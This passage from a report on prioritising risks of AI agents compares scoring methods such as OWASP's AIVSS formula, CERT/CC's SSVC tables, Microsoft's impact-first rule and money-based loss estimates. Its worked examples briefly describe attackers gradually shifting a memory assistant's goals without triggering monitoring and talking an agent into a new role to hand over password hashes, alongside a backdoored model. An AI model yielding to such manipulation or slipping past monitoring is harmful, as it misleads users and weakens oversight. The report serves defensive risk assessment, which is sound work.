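In a sum, high ratings can make up for a low one. Suppose an attack would do the worst possible harm, have long-term effects and be trivial to attempt, but has never succeeded. Its base is 0.35 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.70, so it scores 7.0, which is High. If the attack also works by influencing the model's reasoning, it scores 8.4. A product has the opposite fault, since one very low rating can give a scenario a low score however high the other ratings are.

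The cap removes distinctions among the highest scores. With the 1.20 multiplier, every base of 0.84 or more becomes 10.0. If all three multipliers apply and the platform multiplies them together, a base of 0.66 is enough to reach 10.0. Organisations can change the weights or replace the formula, as Shen and colleagues encourage, but they should first check which base scores reach the cap.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use a weighted sum for results that an attack has already produced. In their system, one model writes attacks on a target, and another, the judge, decides whether the target failed. For each failure, the judge gives a severity, a blast radius (how far the harm spreads) and a reproducibility from 1 to 5, and its confidence from 0 to 1. The weights in their experiments give

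$$\text{Risk} = 0.35 \times \text{severity} + 0.25 \times \text{blast radius} + 0.20 \times \text{reproducibility} + 0.20 \times (5 \times \text{confidence})$$

A score of 4.2 or more is P0, the top priority. P1 starts at 3.2 and P2 at 2.0, and anything lower is P3.

### Confidence inside the score

The judge's confidence can move this score by a whole point out of five. A failure with a severity of 5, a blast radius of 5 and a reproducibility of 3 scores 4.5 and gets priority P0 if the judge's confidence is 0.9. If the confidence is 0.2, the same failure scores 3.8 and gets priority P1, even though the possible harm is the same.

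The judge's certainty can even make a trivial failure outscore a serious one. A failure with the lowest severity and blast radius scores 2.6 if it always recurs and the judge is certain of it. A failure with the highest severity scores only 2.4 if it is contained, rarely recurs and the judge's confidence is 0.2.

This makes some sense for the system's purpose, because Zhang and colleagues use the score to prioritise review of failures that have already happened in a test, and a doubtful verdict may be a false alarm. They also warn against relying on a single judge, having found that different models agree well on whether a test failed but less well on the size of the risk. Even so, a severe but doubtful finding seems a good candidate for early human review.

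Including confidence in the score makes a poorly understood threat look small. The hypothetical team is least sure about the backdoored model. If low confidence reduced that threat's score, the company would have less reason to investigate it and would remain unsure for longer. The team therefore leaves confidence out of the score and records its doubt only as a range beside the likelihood rating.

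### The AIVSS formula

The full formula for OWASP's AIVSS, in version 0.8 from March 2026, is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

C is the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score, and 10 − C is the gap between that score and the maximum of 10. F is the total for the agent's ten characteristics and ranges from 0 to 10. T is the threat multiplier for known attacks, which is 0.97 by default. M is the mitigation factor: 1.00 for no or weak mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. OWASP tells assessors to use 1.00 unless they can show that the mitigations work.

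One of its examples concerns an online assistant with long-term memory. An attacker gradually shifts the assistant's goal through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers, without setting off any monitoring. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and does little damage.

The assistant gets a full point each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half a point for autonomy. It gets nothing for tools, identity or work with other agents. F is therefore 6.5, and the calculation has three steps:

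1. The room above the CVSS score is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
2. The increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
3. The sum is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which a mitigation factor of 1.00 leaves unchanged. It rounds to 7.1.

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because the agent's characteristics contribute more to the score than the flaw does. The advice is sensible, but the High rating is hard to accept because this assistant has no outside tools and the harm is still that it gives inaccurate answers.

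### Testing the formula

When the mitigation factor is 1, a little algebra turns the formula into

$$10 - \text{AIVSS} = (10 - C) \times \left(1 - \frac{F \times T}{10}\right)$$

The formula therefore shrinks the distance between the CVSS score and 10. In OWASP's examples, F ranges from 6.5 to 9.5, which leaves between 8% and 37% of that distance.

As a result, AIVSS scores cluster near the top of the scale. The ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with one rated Low, three Medium, three High and three Critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with three rated High and seven Critical.

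Ranking OWASP's own examples by AIVSS instead of CVSS changes the order of only one of the 45 possible pairs. Cascading failures overtake identity impersonation, by 9.4 to 9.3. OWASP nonetheless says the process can significantly reshuffle findings, and so advises teams to rank by AIVSS. It also tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, and both of these scores are Critical. A company that followed both pieces of advice would have seven findings tied for first place, compared with three under CVSS.

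The problem is worse for a single agent with many flaws. If an agent has a total of 7.5, the median in the examples, and the other settings stay at their defaults, every flaw in it is rated at least High, however trivial, and every flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more is rated Critical.

The mitigation factor, by contrast, can lower a score substantially. A strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so a strongly mitigated threat can score at most 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP set the factor's minimum at 0.67 because it believes no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent, and it describes the value as provisional. In the supply-chain example, a malicious library that takes over the whole computer scores 9.7. With strong mitigation it would score 6.5, below the 7.1 for the assistant that gives inaccurate answers.

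For the agent with a total of 7.5, strong mitigation gives every flaw a score between 4.9 and 6.7, which is Medium. A three-level mitigation rating would then decide the band almost by itself. The invented team could more easily defend adjusting likelihood or impact to reflect what each control does.

Some facts also count more than once. In OWASP's example about missing logs, CVSS rates the missing logs as the flaw, and the agent also gets a full point for opacity because of them. Assessors may also disagree about whether the ten ratings describe the agent or the particular attack. The definitions concern what the agent can do, but the examples often give a zero because a characteristic plays no part in the attack. Rating the agent would give the invented coding agent one total for all its flaws, while rating the attack would give each flaw its own total.

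Scenario 6 gets no AIVSS score, because it has no CVSS score to start from.

### Averages and the contributor survey

OWASP warns assessors not to average AIVSS scores across findings, since the scores are ordinal and their average would have no meaningful interpretation. The warning is right, and it also applies to the AIVSS formula, which uses F/10, the average of ten ordinal characteristic ratings.

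The bands don't remove the difficulty, because a half-point disagreement about one characteristic could still change which band a flaw falls in. OWASP treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but says that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High. That boundary is the same kind of threshold as DREAD's 6.5.

In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank ten risk categories. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score.

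These results don't necessarily conflict, because OWASP scored only one example per category. The scored example of goal manipulation involves inaccurate answers, but OWASP also describes an attack in that category where someone persuades an agent to adopt a new role and hand over password hashes, the scrambled versions of passwords that a system stores. That attack would do far more damage and would presumably start from a higher CVSS score. A team that used the ten scores to rank the categories would therefore get a ranking that depends on which examples OWASP chose.

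The survey also has limits. Its respondents had all contributed to the project, and the highest and lowest averages differed by only 31% of the scale. OWASP interprets this narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but it could also mean that respondents disagreed and averaging hid their differences.

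## Decision tables, impact-first rules and probability estimates

Multiplying ratings or taking their weighted sum gives misleading priorities mainly because the ratings show only the order of the levels, not the distance between them. A team can avoid this problem by looking up the priority in a table, ranking scenarios by impact before considering likelihood, or replacing the ratings with probabilities and amounts of money.

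### Reading the priority from a table

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 for deciding how soon to fix a software flaw. The rater picks a level for each of a few factors, finds that combination in a table, and reads off the required action. The car industry's action-priority table works the same way. *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, describes the version the agency recommends, in which five factors lead to one of four decisions. The lowest is Track, and the highest is Act, which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

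CERT/CC's draft table for AI agents combines the exploitation and systemic impact scales described earlier with a new factor, the agentic impact level, which reflects how much the agent can do on its own. A *copilot* works under human oversight and is not permitted to execute code. A *specialist* has significant autonomy and can use powerful tools within one domain. A *prime mover* has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic. Each of the three factors has three levels, which gives 27 combinations.

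| Agent | Systemic impact | No known method of attack | Public method | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
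| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

One combination leads to Defer, seven to Scheduled, 11 to Out-of-cycle and eight to Immediate. According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, Defer means doing nothing for now, though many organisations will still want to fix such flaws within about 90 days. Scheduled work is done during regular maintenance, and Out-of-cycle work is done sooner. Immediate means using all possible resources and pausing normal operations if necessary.

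CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* uses a second table to set the agent's level. Its inputs are the agent's power to act, how far its surroundings and memory can change its behaviour, and how predictable it is. Of the 27 combinations, 16 classify the agent as a specialist, seven as a prime mover and four as a copilot. Each input summarises four characteristics, most of which are also on OWASP's list of ten. A single table for all 12 characteristics would need 3¹², or 531,441, rows.

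A GitHub user, ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, submitted the table to the SSVC project in November 2025 as work in progress, and its introduction is still a placeholder. A team that wants to use the table should check for a newer version first.

### Two scenarios in the table

The invented company's support agent sends email and issues small refunds by itself but needs approval for larger ones, so its power to act is moderate. Customers' messages influence it within limits, and staff can trace only part of its reasoning. These middle ratings classify it as a specialist. In scenario 1, the leaked customer record, the systemic impact is contained and the method of attack is public, so the result is Scheduled.

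Someone in the workshop could object that last year's mail logs contain about 50 malicious emails, which looks like active exploitation. The disagreement is then about one fact, and everyone can see that accepting the objection changes the result to Out-of-cycle.

The coding agent runs code and uses the internet with little supervision, so its power to act is high. It is a specialist if its surroundings influence it only within controlled limits, and a prime mover if they influence it freely. Scenario 4, the stolen signing keys, is rated Immediate for every kind of agent, because its levels are active (attackers already publish malicious packages) and critical (the theft could threaten the company's survival). The company might have to stop the agent from installing packages until someone moved the keys to another computer.

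The backdoored model had the lowest product of the six scenarios, but it gets a much higher priority here. It is rated Out-of-cycle for a specialist, whether or not an attack method is public. Scenario 6 fits the table badly because it has no attacker, so there is no exploitation to rate.

### What a table gains and loses

SSVC makes it easy to argue about individual results. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends writing the table as a plain list with one row per combination, so that someone can say "I'm unsure about row 16". In the table for agents, if a company questions why a prime mover with a critical impact gets Immediate even when nobody knows how to attack it, it can change that result to Out-of-cycle and leave the other 26 alone. Changing a weight in a formula to correct one score would alter many others.

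CERT/CC treats the outcomes as reflecting an organisation's risk appetite, so two companies can legitimately choose different outcomes for the same row. It advises them to keep the factor definitions unchanged, because otherwise they can't tell where they differ.

A team that fills in its own table should check that a worse level never leads to a less urgent outcome. The draft for AI agents passes. The team should also check how often each distinction changes the outcome. In the draft, moving from no known method to a public method changes the outcome in only three of nine cases, while moving from a public method to active exploitation changes it in eight. Raters should therefore spend most of their time deciding whether attackers are using a method, and less on whether it is public.

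Large tables make raters gather details that don't affect the result. CERT/CC suggests that a table with four outcomes may be too big once it has 60 rows. The invented team's impact and likelihood scales would produce 25 rows, and adding detectability would raise that to 125.

The main drawback of a decision table is that it sorts scenarios into a few groups without ranking the scenarios within each group. In the draft, 19 of the 27 combinations lead to the two most urgent outcomes. Because the agent's level applies to the whole system, only nine combinations are possible for any one agent. For a prime mover, five of those nine are Immediate.

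Studies of ordinary software flaws have found ratings crowded at both ends of the scale. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied SSVC to 659 records of flaws in a reconstruction of a Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. Of these, 621 received the lowest of the four outcomes and two received the highest. This does not rank the 621, but it may be enough for a team that mainly wants to know which of the flaws deserve attention now, since it singles out the other 38.

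Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, scored 600 flaws in Microsoft products. A few dozen flaws reached the top three SSVC groups when they set the impact on the organisation's mission and the public to medium, and more than half did when they set it to high. SSVC will therefore be less useful for ranking flaws in an organisation that considers all its systems essential. A workshop list is likely to be crowded near the top too, because people add the scenarios that worry them.

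Turning the outcomes back into numbers is one way to solve this, but it brings back the problem that the table had solved, because the ranking then depends on the numbers chosen. Hellsten and colleagues propose a formula in which Track counts as 2 and Attend, the second-highest outcome, counts as 8, though they acknowledge that these numbers are a heuristic. The formula multiplies a tenth of the outcome's number by the CVSS score, then adjusts for the probability of exploitation. Before that adjustment, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 and an outcome of Track gets 1.8, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 4 and an outcome of Attend gets 3.2. If Track counted as 4, the first flaw would get 3.6 and rank above the second.

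### Microsoft's case for putting impact first

Microsoft's February 2026 post argues against multiplying impact by likelihood at all. The argument has three steps:

1. In a system that people use on a massive scale, even rare failures happen often.
2. Multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood "often creates false comfort" and pressure to dismiss severe risks.
3. Impact should therefore set the priority, and likelihood should determine the kind of response.

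Rare failures add up over many interactions, which is a reason to state likelihood per year rather than leave it out of the priority. A one-in-a-million behaviour that occurs thousands of times a day is practically certain to occur within a year, so it belongs at the highest likelihood level, where multiplying likelihood by impact would not hide it. If that level still understates how often the behaviour occurs, the company can rate the combined impact of a year's failures.

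The period matters just as much for published probabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. For 113 flaws, Hellsten and colleagues report a median of 3%. When they extended the period to a year, assuming a constant monthly chance, the median rose to 35%.

The warning about false comfort is right for ordinal scores, which put the backdoored model in the Low band despite its impact of 5, but it is much weaker for estimates in probabilities and dollars. Suppose the backdoored model has a 0.5% chance each year of costing $20 million. Its average cost is $100,000 a year, more than three times the $30,000 that the company loses to undue refunds in three bad months. Ranking by average cost would therefore not put the backdoored model at the bottom of the list.

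But even a correct average can mislead a company about a loss it could not survive. Losing $100,000 every year costs the same on average as losing $20 million once in 200 years. The invented company could probably afford the yearly loss, but the single large one would put it out of business, so later years without a loss could not make up for it. Savings elsewhere cannot make up for deaths either. For harms of this kind, Microsoft's warning applies however carefully the team measures.

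Severe harms shouldn't be ignored just because they are unlikely, but that doesn't mean a difference in impact should always outweigh likelihood. On the invented scales, a 0.1% chance of losing $6 million has an impact of 5, while a 90% chance of losing $4 million has an impact of 4. An impact-first rule ranks the first scenario higher, although its average loss is $6,000 and the second's is $3.6 million.

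Any rule that gives one factor complete precedence lets that factor override even large differences in the others. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool, sorts flaws in AI systems first by whether an assessor has confirmed that a related risk factor is present, and then by CVSS severity. This sensibly avoids arithmetic on ordinal scores, but it puts a low-severity flaw with a confirmed factor ahead of a critical flaw with a factor that nobody has evaluated.

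### The six scenarios in impact-first order

If the invented team ranks its scenarios by impact and uses likelihood only to break ties, the order is 4, 5, 6, 3, 1, 2.

| Rank | Scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Rank by likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4. Stolen signing keys | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5. Backdoored model | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6. Entry into an outside system | 4 | 3 | 2= |
| 4 | 3. Poisoned knowledge base | 4 | 2 | 5 |
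| 5 | 1. Leaked customer record | 3 | 4 | 2= |
| 6 | 2. Undue refunds | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The backdoored model rises from last to second. This ranking is also less sensitive to likelihood, the rating the team is least sure of. Raising the backdoored model's likelihood from 1 to 2 would double its product but not change its place in the impact-first order. Lowering its impact from 5 to 4 would move it down to fourth, so a team using this rule should spend more of its time on the impact ratings.

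Likelihood then helps the team choose a response. Microsoft suggests human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The undue refunds happen several months a year, so an automatic pause when refunds surge makes more sense than asking staff to read every conversation. For the backdoored model, the company could have a specialist review the most sensitive code and write a plan for replacing the model.

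This advice works less well when harm is fast or hard to detect. Human review would come too late to stop the theft of the signing keys and would probably miss the false payment details, so the team needs to consider speed and detectability as well as likelihood.

### When most scenarios are severe

Four of the six invented scenarios have an impact of 4 or 5. In a workshop about an agent that controls a power station, the team might give 15 of 20 scenarios an impact of 5. The impact-first rule would then rank most of the list by likelihood. Giving all 15 the highest priority would not help, because the team could not start on all of them at once.

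The rule also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If impact alone sets the priority, anyone who wants a fix will argue for a 5, and people can imagine a way for almost any failure to end in disaster. Asking them to describe each step between the attack and the harm limits this. The team can also split the highest level, for example by separating losses above $50 million from those just above $5 million.

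Microsoft requires an explicit response plan for every threat and says that severe risks demand "attention regardless of frequency". Attention can mean that a named manager has seen the scenario and approved a plan, rather than that the company repairs it immediately. Under that reading, a company can give attention to 15 severe scenarios and still decide which to fix first.

### Estimating in probabilities and money

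The third approach replaces levels with ranges. Each estimator gives one range for how often a scenario happens and another for how much each event costs. A 90% range is one the estimator is 90% sure contains the true value. The expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average cost of an event.

For scenario 3, the poisoned knowledge base, the invented team has already estimated a 15% chance each year that someone plants false payment details. Suppose it now gives a 90% range of $10,000 to $450,000 for the cost, including what customers lose. Losses like this often follow a lopsided pattern, with many moderate losses and a few very large ones. The team therefore assumes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The calculation is as follows:

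1. The median cost is √(10,000 × 450,000), or about $67,000.
2. The spread of the logarithm, σ, is ln(450,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.16, because a 90% range of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide.
3. The average cost is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or about $131,000. It is almost twice the median because of the few very large losses.
4. The expected loss is 15% of $131,000, or about $20,000 a year.

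The team can also simulate 100,000 possible years on a computer. In each year, the attack has a 15% chance of happening, and if it happens, the program draws its cost at random from the distribution. About 85,000 of the years have no loss. About 4,600, or 4.6%, have a loss above $120,000, which is close to the team's earlier estimate of 4.5% for an attack that deceives 300 customers. About 1,900 have a loss above $250,000.

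Expected loss alone doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. The undue refunds have the higher expected loss, $30,000 a year, but 12 bad months in a row would cost only $120,000. The poisoned knowledge base has a lower expected loss but is much more likely to cause a loss above $250,000.

For a single scenario, a formula gives the same answers as the simulation. Simulation is more useful for several scenarios together. A team can add their average losses, but adding their pessimistic losses would overstate the pessimistic total, because the scenarios rarely all go badly in the same year unless they have a common cause.

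### A law firm's estimates

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with the assets an organisation wants to protect. Users draw the system's architecture in a tool called ThreatFinderAI, which identifies the assets in the diagram and suggests threats and controls from public catalogues. Experts then estimate the losses that could remain with the controls in place. The tool simulates these losses 100,000 times. It draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counting independent events, and the cost of each event from a log-normal distribution.

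In the case study, a legal advice company considered using a language model to draft objection letters from customer data. The company was most concerned about confidentiality. After filtering the suggestions, the team focused on sensitive data leaking through the prompt and on sensitive or copyrighted text appearing in the output. The company planned to anonymise the data and review each letter, but expected neither control to work perfectly. The table gives the estimates and results in Swiss francs.

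| Loss | Events in ten years | Cost per event | Median result | Pessimistic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The results don't seem to follow from the estimates. Two fines of 100,000 francs total less than the pessimistic result for fines. In the other two rows, the largest number of events multiplied by the largest cost is also less than the pessimistic result. The experts were 90% or 95% confident in their ranges, so losses this large should be rare, but the tool gives them more than a one-in-five chance. Von der Assen and colleagues also call the results annualised, although the numbers of events cover ten years.

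Despite these problems, losing customers is still the largest risk. At the midpoints of the ranges, lost customers would cost 750,000 francs over ten years, compared with 125,000 for the dispute and 55,000 for the fines. One suggested response is to let customers choose between a cheaper, partly automated service and one carried out entirely by experts. Von der Assen and colleagues admit that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because there is so little data on AI risks. But a team can check a simulation's arithmetic, and a few multiplications are enough to find an error this large.

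Adding up the results can also count the same loss more than once. Kovrr's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 Into Expected Loss* (2026), a vendor's blog post, warns against giving each of the ten OWASP risk categories for agents its own expected loss. The total would be too high because the categories describe different stages of the same incidents. In scenario 1, for example, the attacker manipulates the agent's instructions and the agent then misuses its lookup tool, but the company pays for only one leaked record. Kovrr has a commercial interest in such calculations, but the point is sound and is another reason to estimate whole scenarios instead of techniques.

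### The objection of false precision

Many people distrust these estimates because they look more exact than they are. For example, the $20,000 expected loss for the poisoned knowledge base depends on a rough guess that the probability is 15%. Managers may remember the dollar figure and forget the guess, much as teams at Microsoft kept using DREAD scores without defining what the scores meant.

Defenders of probability estimates reply that a range shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a rating of 2 does not. If the chance that someone plants false payment details is between 5% and 30%, the expected loss is between about $7,000 and $39,000 a year. That range is wide but may be narrow enough for a decision. Suppose a program that checks account numbers in outgoing email costs $4,000 a year and prevents nine-tenths of the loss. Even at the low end, it would prevent about $5,900 in losses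 a year, so it would be worth buying. If it cost $20,000, the company would first need a better estimate of the chance of an attack.

The reply holds only if the ranges are honest and the probabilities reasonably accurate, which is difficult to check. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of flaws later known to be under attack had previously scored above 50% on EPSS. They see this as a failure to predict exploitation, but the probabilities could still have been accurate. If 1,000 flaws each score 10% and the scores are accurate, attackers should exploit about 100 of them, none of which scored above 50%. A fairer test is whether attackers exploit about a tenth of the flaws that score 10%. A workshop with six scenarios has far too few results for this test.

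For some scenarios, an honest probability range is too wide to be useful. If the backdoored model has between a 0.01% and a 1% chance each year of costing $20 million, its expected loss is between $2,000 and $200,000 a year. That range runs from well below the expected loss from undue refunds to well above it, so the team can't rank the scenario this way, but it has a good reason to look for better evidence.

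### Choosing a rule

Estimates in money are worth the effort when the company is deciding whether to buy an expensive control or insurance and has some evidence about likelihood. The invented company has accounts, mail logs and test results for the refunds and the leaked record, so it could make useful estimates for both. Estimating every scenario this way would take more time than most workshops have.

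Ranking by impact suits a short list where a few scenarios could end the company or kill someone and nobody can say how likely they are. It is less useful for prioritising everyday losses, because a frequent loss can cost more in total than a larger but rare one.

For routine ratings, a table is probably best, because people can apply it quickly and see why they got each result. It can also include the sound part of Microsoft's argument if the invented team gives every scenario with an impact of 5 at least a High priority, however unlikely, and lets likelihood count for more at lower impact levels. If too many scenarios then reached the highest priority, the team could make money estimates for only those scenarios to decide which to fix first.

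## Fixing the criteria before the workshop

A team that picks its combination rule after rating the scenarios can pick the rule that gives the ranking it wants. The invented backdoored model scenario comes last when the team multiplies likelihood by impact, but second when it ranks by impact first. A manager who wanted to postpone work on it would only have to argue for multiplication. People who already think a scenario is unimportant will tend to find that argument convincing, so this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

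Undefined scales create the same problem. If nobody has decided whether a scale includes customers' losses, the finance director can leave them out when rating scenario 3 while the head of customer support includes them, and each will arrive at the priority they expected.

The remedy is a short criteria sheet that the team agrees on before anyone lists a scenario. Someone who knows the scoring rule can still choose ratings to get the priority they want, but the sheet's anchors make this harder. To rate impact at 4, for example, they have to show how the loss would exceed $250,000.

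### The invented company's sheet

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, agreed a week before the workshop |
| Scope | The support agent and the coding agent, with their present tools and data |
| Period | Twelve months from the workshop |
| Controls | Only those running on the day of the workshop |
| Harm | The worst credible outcome for everyone affected, after recovery |
| Scales | Five anchored levels each for impact and likelihood; detectability noted beside them |
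| Combination rule | The priority table below |
| Unknowns | Record a range for likelihood; if nobody can give one, use 3 and mark the priority provisional; if in doubt about an irreversible harm, use the higher impact |
| Ties | Higher impact first, then higher likelihood, then harder to detect |
| Never acceptable | An agent signs a software release, or enters an outside system without its owner's permission |
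| Overrides | The head of security may move a priority by one level, giving a written reason and an end date; the finance director must also sign if the priority goes down |

This is the priority table, with High as the minimum for an impact of 5.

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact 5 | High | High | Critical | Critical | Critical |
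| Impact 4 | Medium | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| Impact 3 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Impact 2 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Impact 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Scoring an unknown likelihood as 3 is a compromise. Assuming the worst, as CVSS does, would push every poorly understood scenario to the top, and people would be rewarded for not investigating if the workshop assumed the best. With a likelihood of 3, impact decides the priority, from Low for a minor harm to Critical for a severe one. A provisional priority will become permanent unless a named person is responsible for looking for evidence and has a date for reporting back.

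### Outcomes that nobody may accept

Microsoft advises teams to set "never do" boundaries for an AI system, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people affected, it recommends rethinking the feature instead of accepting the risk by default.

It's best to write these entries as actions, such as "The agent never signs a release", which engineers can enforce by keeping the signing keys where the agent can't use them. No company can guarantee an outcome such as "No customer ever loses money", because the chance of a loss is never zero.

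An entry on this list doesn't change a scenario's priority, but it means the team can't simply accept the risk. For scenario 6, a manager might have settled for the existing automatic alert. Under the sheet, the team must either block connections to systems that aren't on the approved list or remove the agent's internet access.

### What each priority obliges

| Priority | Deadline | Who may accept the risk instead | For how long |
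|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Restrict or stop the agent within two days; fix within 30 days | The board | 30 days |
| High | Plan within two weeks; fix within 90 days | The managing director, or the board if the impact is 5 | Six months |
| Medium | Fix within six months | The head of the department that uses the agent | One year |
| Low | Review at the next workshop | The agent's owner | Until the next workshop |

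Every scenario also has one person, not a department, as its owner. Risk acceptance expires, so a manager who accepted a risk in a hurry has to reconsider it.

Agreeing these obligations in advance helps test whether a "Critical" rating would commit managers to act or only express worry. If they would never stop an agent within two days, they should say so before a scenario is rated Critical, and choose a deadline they would keep.

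The developers of the most advanced AI models often leave this part vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision.

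An override should change the priority and leave the ratings alone. If the head of security thinks a Medium scenario should be High, raising its impact rating from 3 to 4 would make it High but would also record a false statement about harm. The record should show the ratings, the priority from the table, the new priority, the reason for the override, who made it and when it ends. Lowering a priority takes two signatures because people are under more pressure to lower priorities than to raise them, especially near a deadline.

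Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, contains a similar safeguard. The chief executive and a designated officer normally approve the company's risk reports. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. It seems a good principle for overrides generally that more independent people should judge a convenient argument.

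### Trying the rule on known cases

Before the workshop, the invented team tests a first draft of its priority table on six events that its managers understand well. Three managers compare the events in pairs and agree an order of urgency without seeing the table. The team then rates each event and looks up its priority in the draft.

| Managers' order | Event | Impact | Likelihood | Draft priority | Final priority |
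|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals encrypt every server and demand a ransom | 5 | 2 | High | High |
| 2 | A departing employee takes 3,000 customers' details | 4 | 3 | High | High |
| 3 | The website fails on a busy day, costing $60,000 | 3 | 4 | Medium | High |
| 4 | A fire in the server room costs $400,000 | 4 | 2 | High | Medium |
| 5 | Staff pay a fake invoice for $8,000 | 2 | 4 | Medium | Medium |
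| 6 | Thieves take an encrypted laptop worth $900 | 1 | 5 | Low | Low |

The draft puts one of the 15 possible pairs in the wrong order, the website failure and the fire. The managers' order is sensible because the website failure, with a 70% chance, costs $42,000 a year on average, while the fire, with a 3% chance, costs $12,000. The team therefore changes two cells of the table. Four pairs still share a priority, but some ties are unavoidable with only four levels.

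In the workshop, the two changed cells raise the leaked customer record (scenario 1) from Medium to High and lower the poisoned knowledge base (scenario 3) from High to Medium. The team changed the cells before anyone had written down either scenario. If it had done so after the workshop, the people worried about the knowledge base could reasonably have suspected the team of choosing the changes to get these ratings.

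A table adjusted to fit six cases will fit them whether or not it works on others, so the team should set a few other cases aside and test the table on them only after the last adjustment. If the managers disagree strongly about how to rank the cases, no table can satisfy them all, and they need to agree on what they value before going on.

### How NIST tested the CVSS equation

Mell, Spring and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind for NIST in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022). They examined the CVSS version 3 equation, which many people had criticised for doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings. One of its terms is raised to the 15th power, and the specification doesn't explain why.

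The CVSS equation began as an attempt to imitate expert judgement. The working group described a set of real flaws and labelled each with one of five severity levels. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in the right range of scores. They couldn't find one that worked for every flaw, so the specification allows scores to be up to 0.5 points outside that range. The group also checked the equation on some flaws outside the original set, but didn't publish enough information for anyone to repeat the work.

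For the new test, 12 members of the working group compared 66 types of flaw, which covered 90% of the scored flaws in the US national database. A program showed them two types at a time, and they judged whether one was much less severe than the other, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe. They were to use their own judgement and ignore the existing scores. Each answer determined the next pair, so nobody had to compare all 2,145. Even so, the task took 3.5 hours on average.

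The researchers combined the answers by voting. Each pair of opposite votes became one vote for "equal", so four votes for "less", two for "equal" and four for "more" became six for "equal". They then built an order from the strongest majorities and dropped 130 comparisons that contradicted stronger ones. This produced 16 groups of flaws, ranked by severity.

An order doesn't determine exact scores, so Mell and colleagues looked for the scores closest to CVSS that kept the experts' order. The average gap was 0.13 points, and the largest was 0.40 when they chose the scores to minimise the largest gap. For 65 of the 66 types, both sets gave the same severity band. The exception scored 6.8 (Medium) under CVSS and 7.2 (High) in the fitted set.

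The test also revealed that one expert had rated everything backwards. That expert's answers disagreed with the others' on 82% of comparisons. After the researchers reversed the answers and checked with the expert, the figure fell to 26%. A workshop that only averaged its ratings could easily miss such an error.

Mell and colleagues agree with critics that arithmetic of this kind is usually invalid, but they argue that it's acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws and somebody has tested the ranking. On this view, nobody needs to justify how the equation works as long as it gives the right output. This is a fair defence of a tested equation, but it doesn't extend to the many workshop formulas that nobody has tested.

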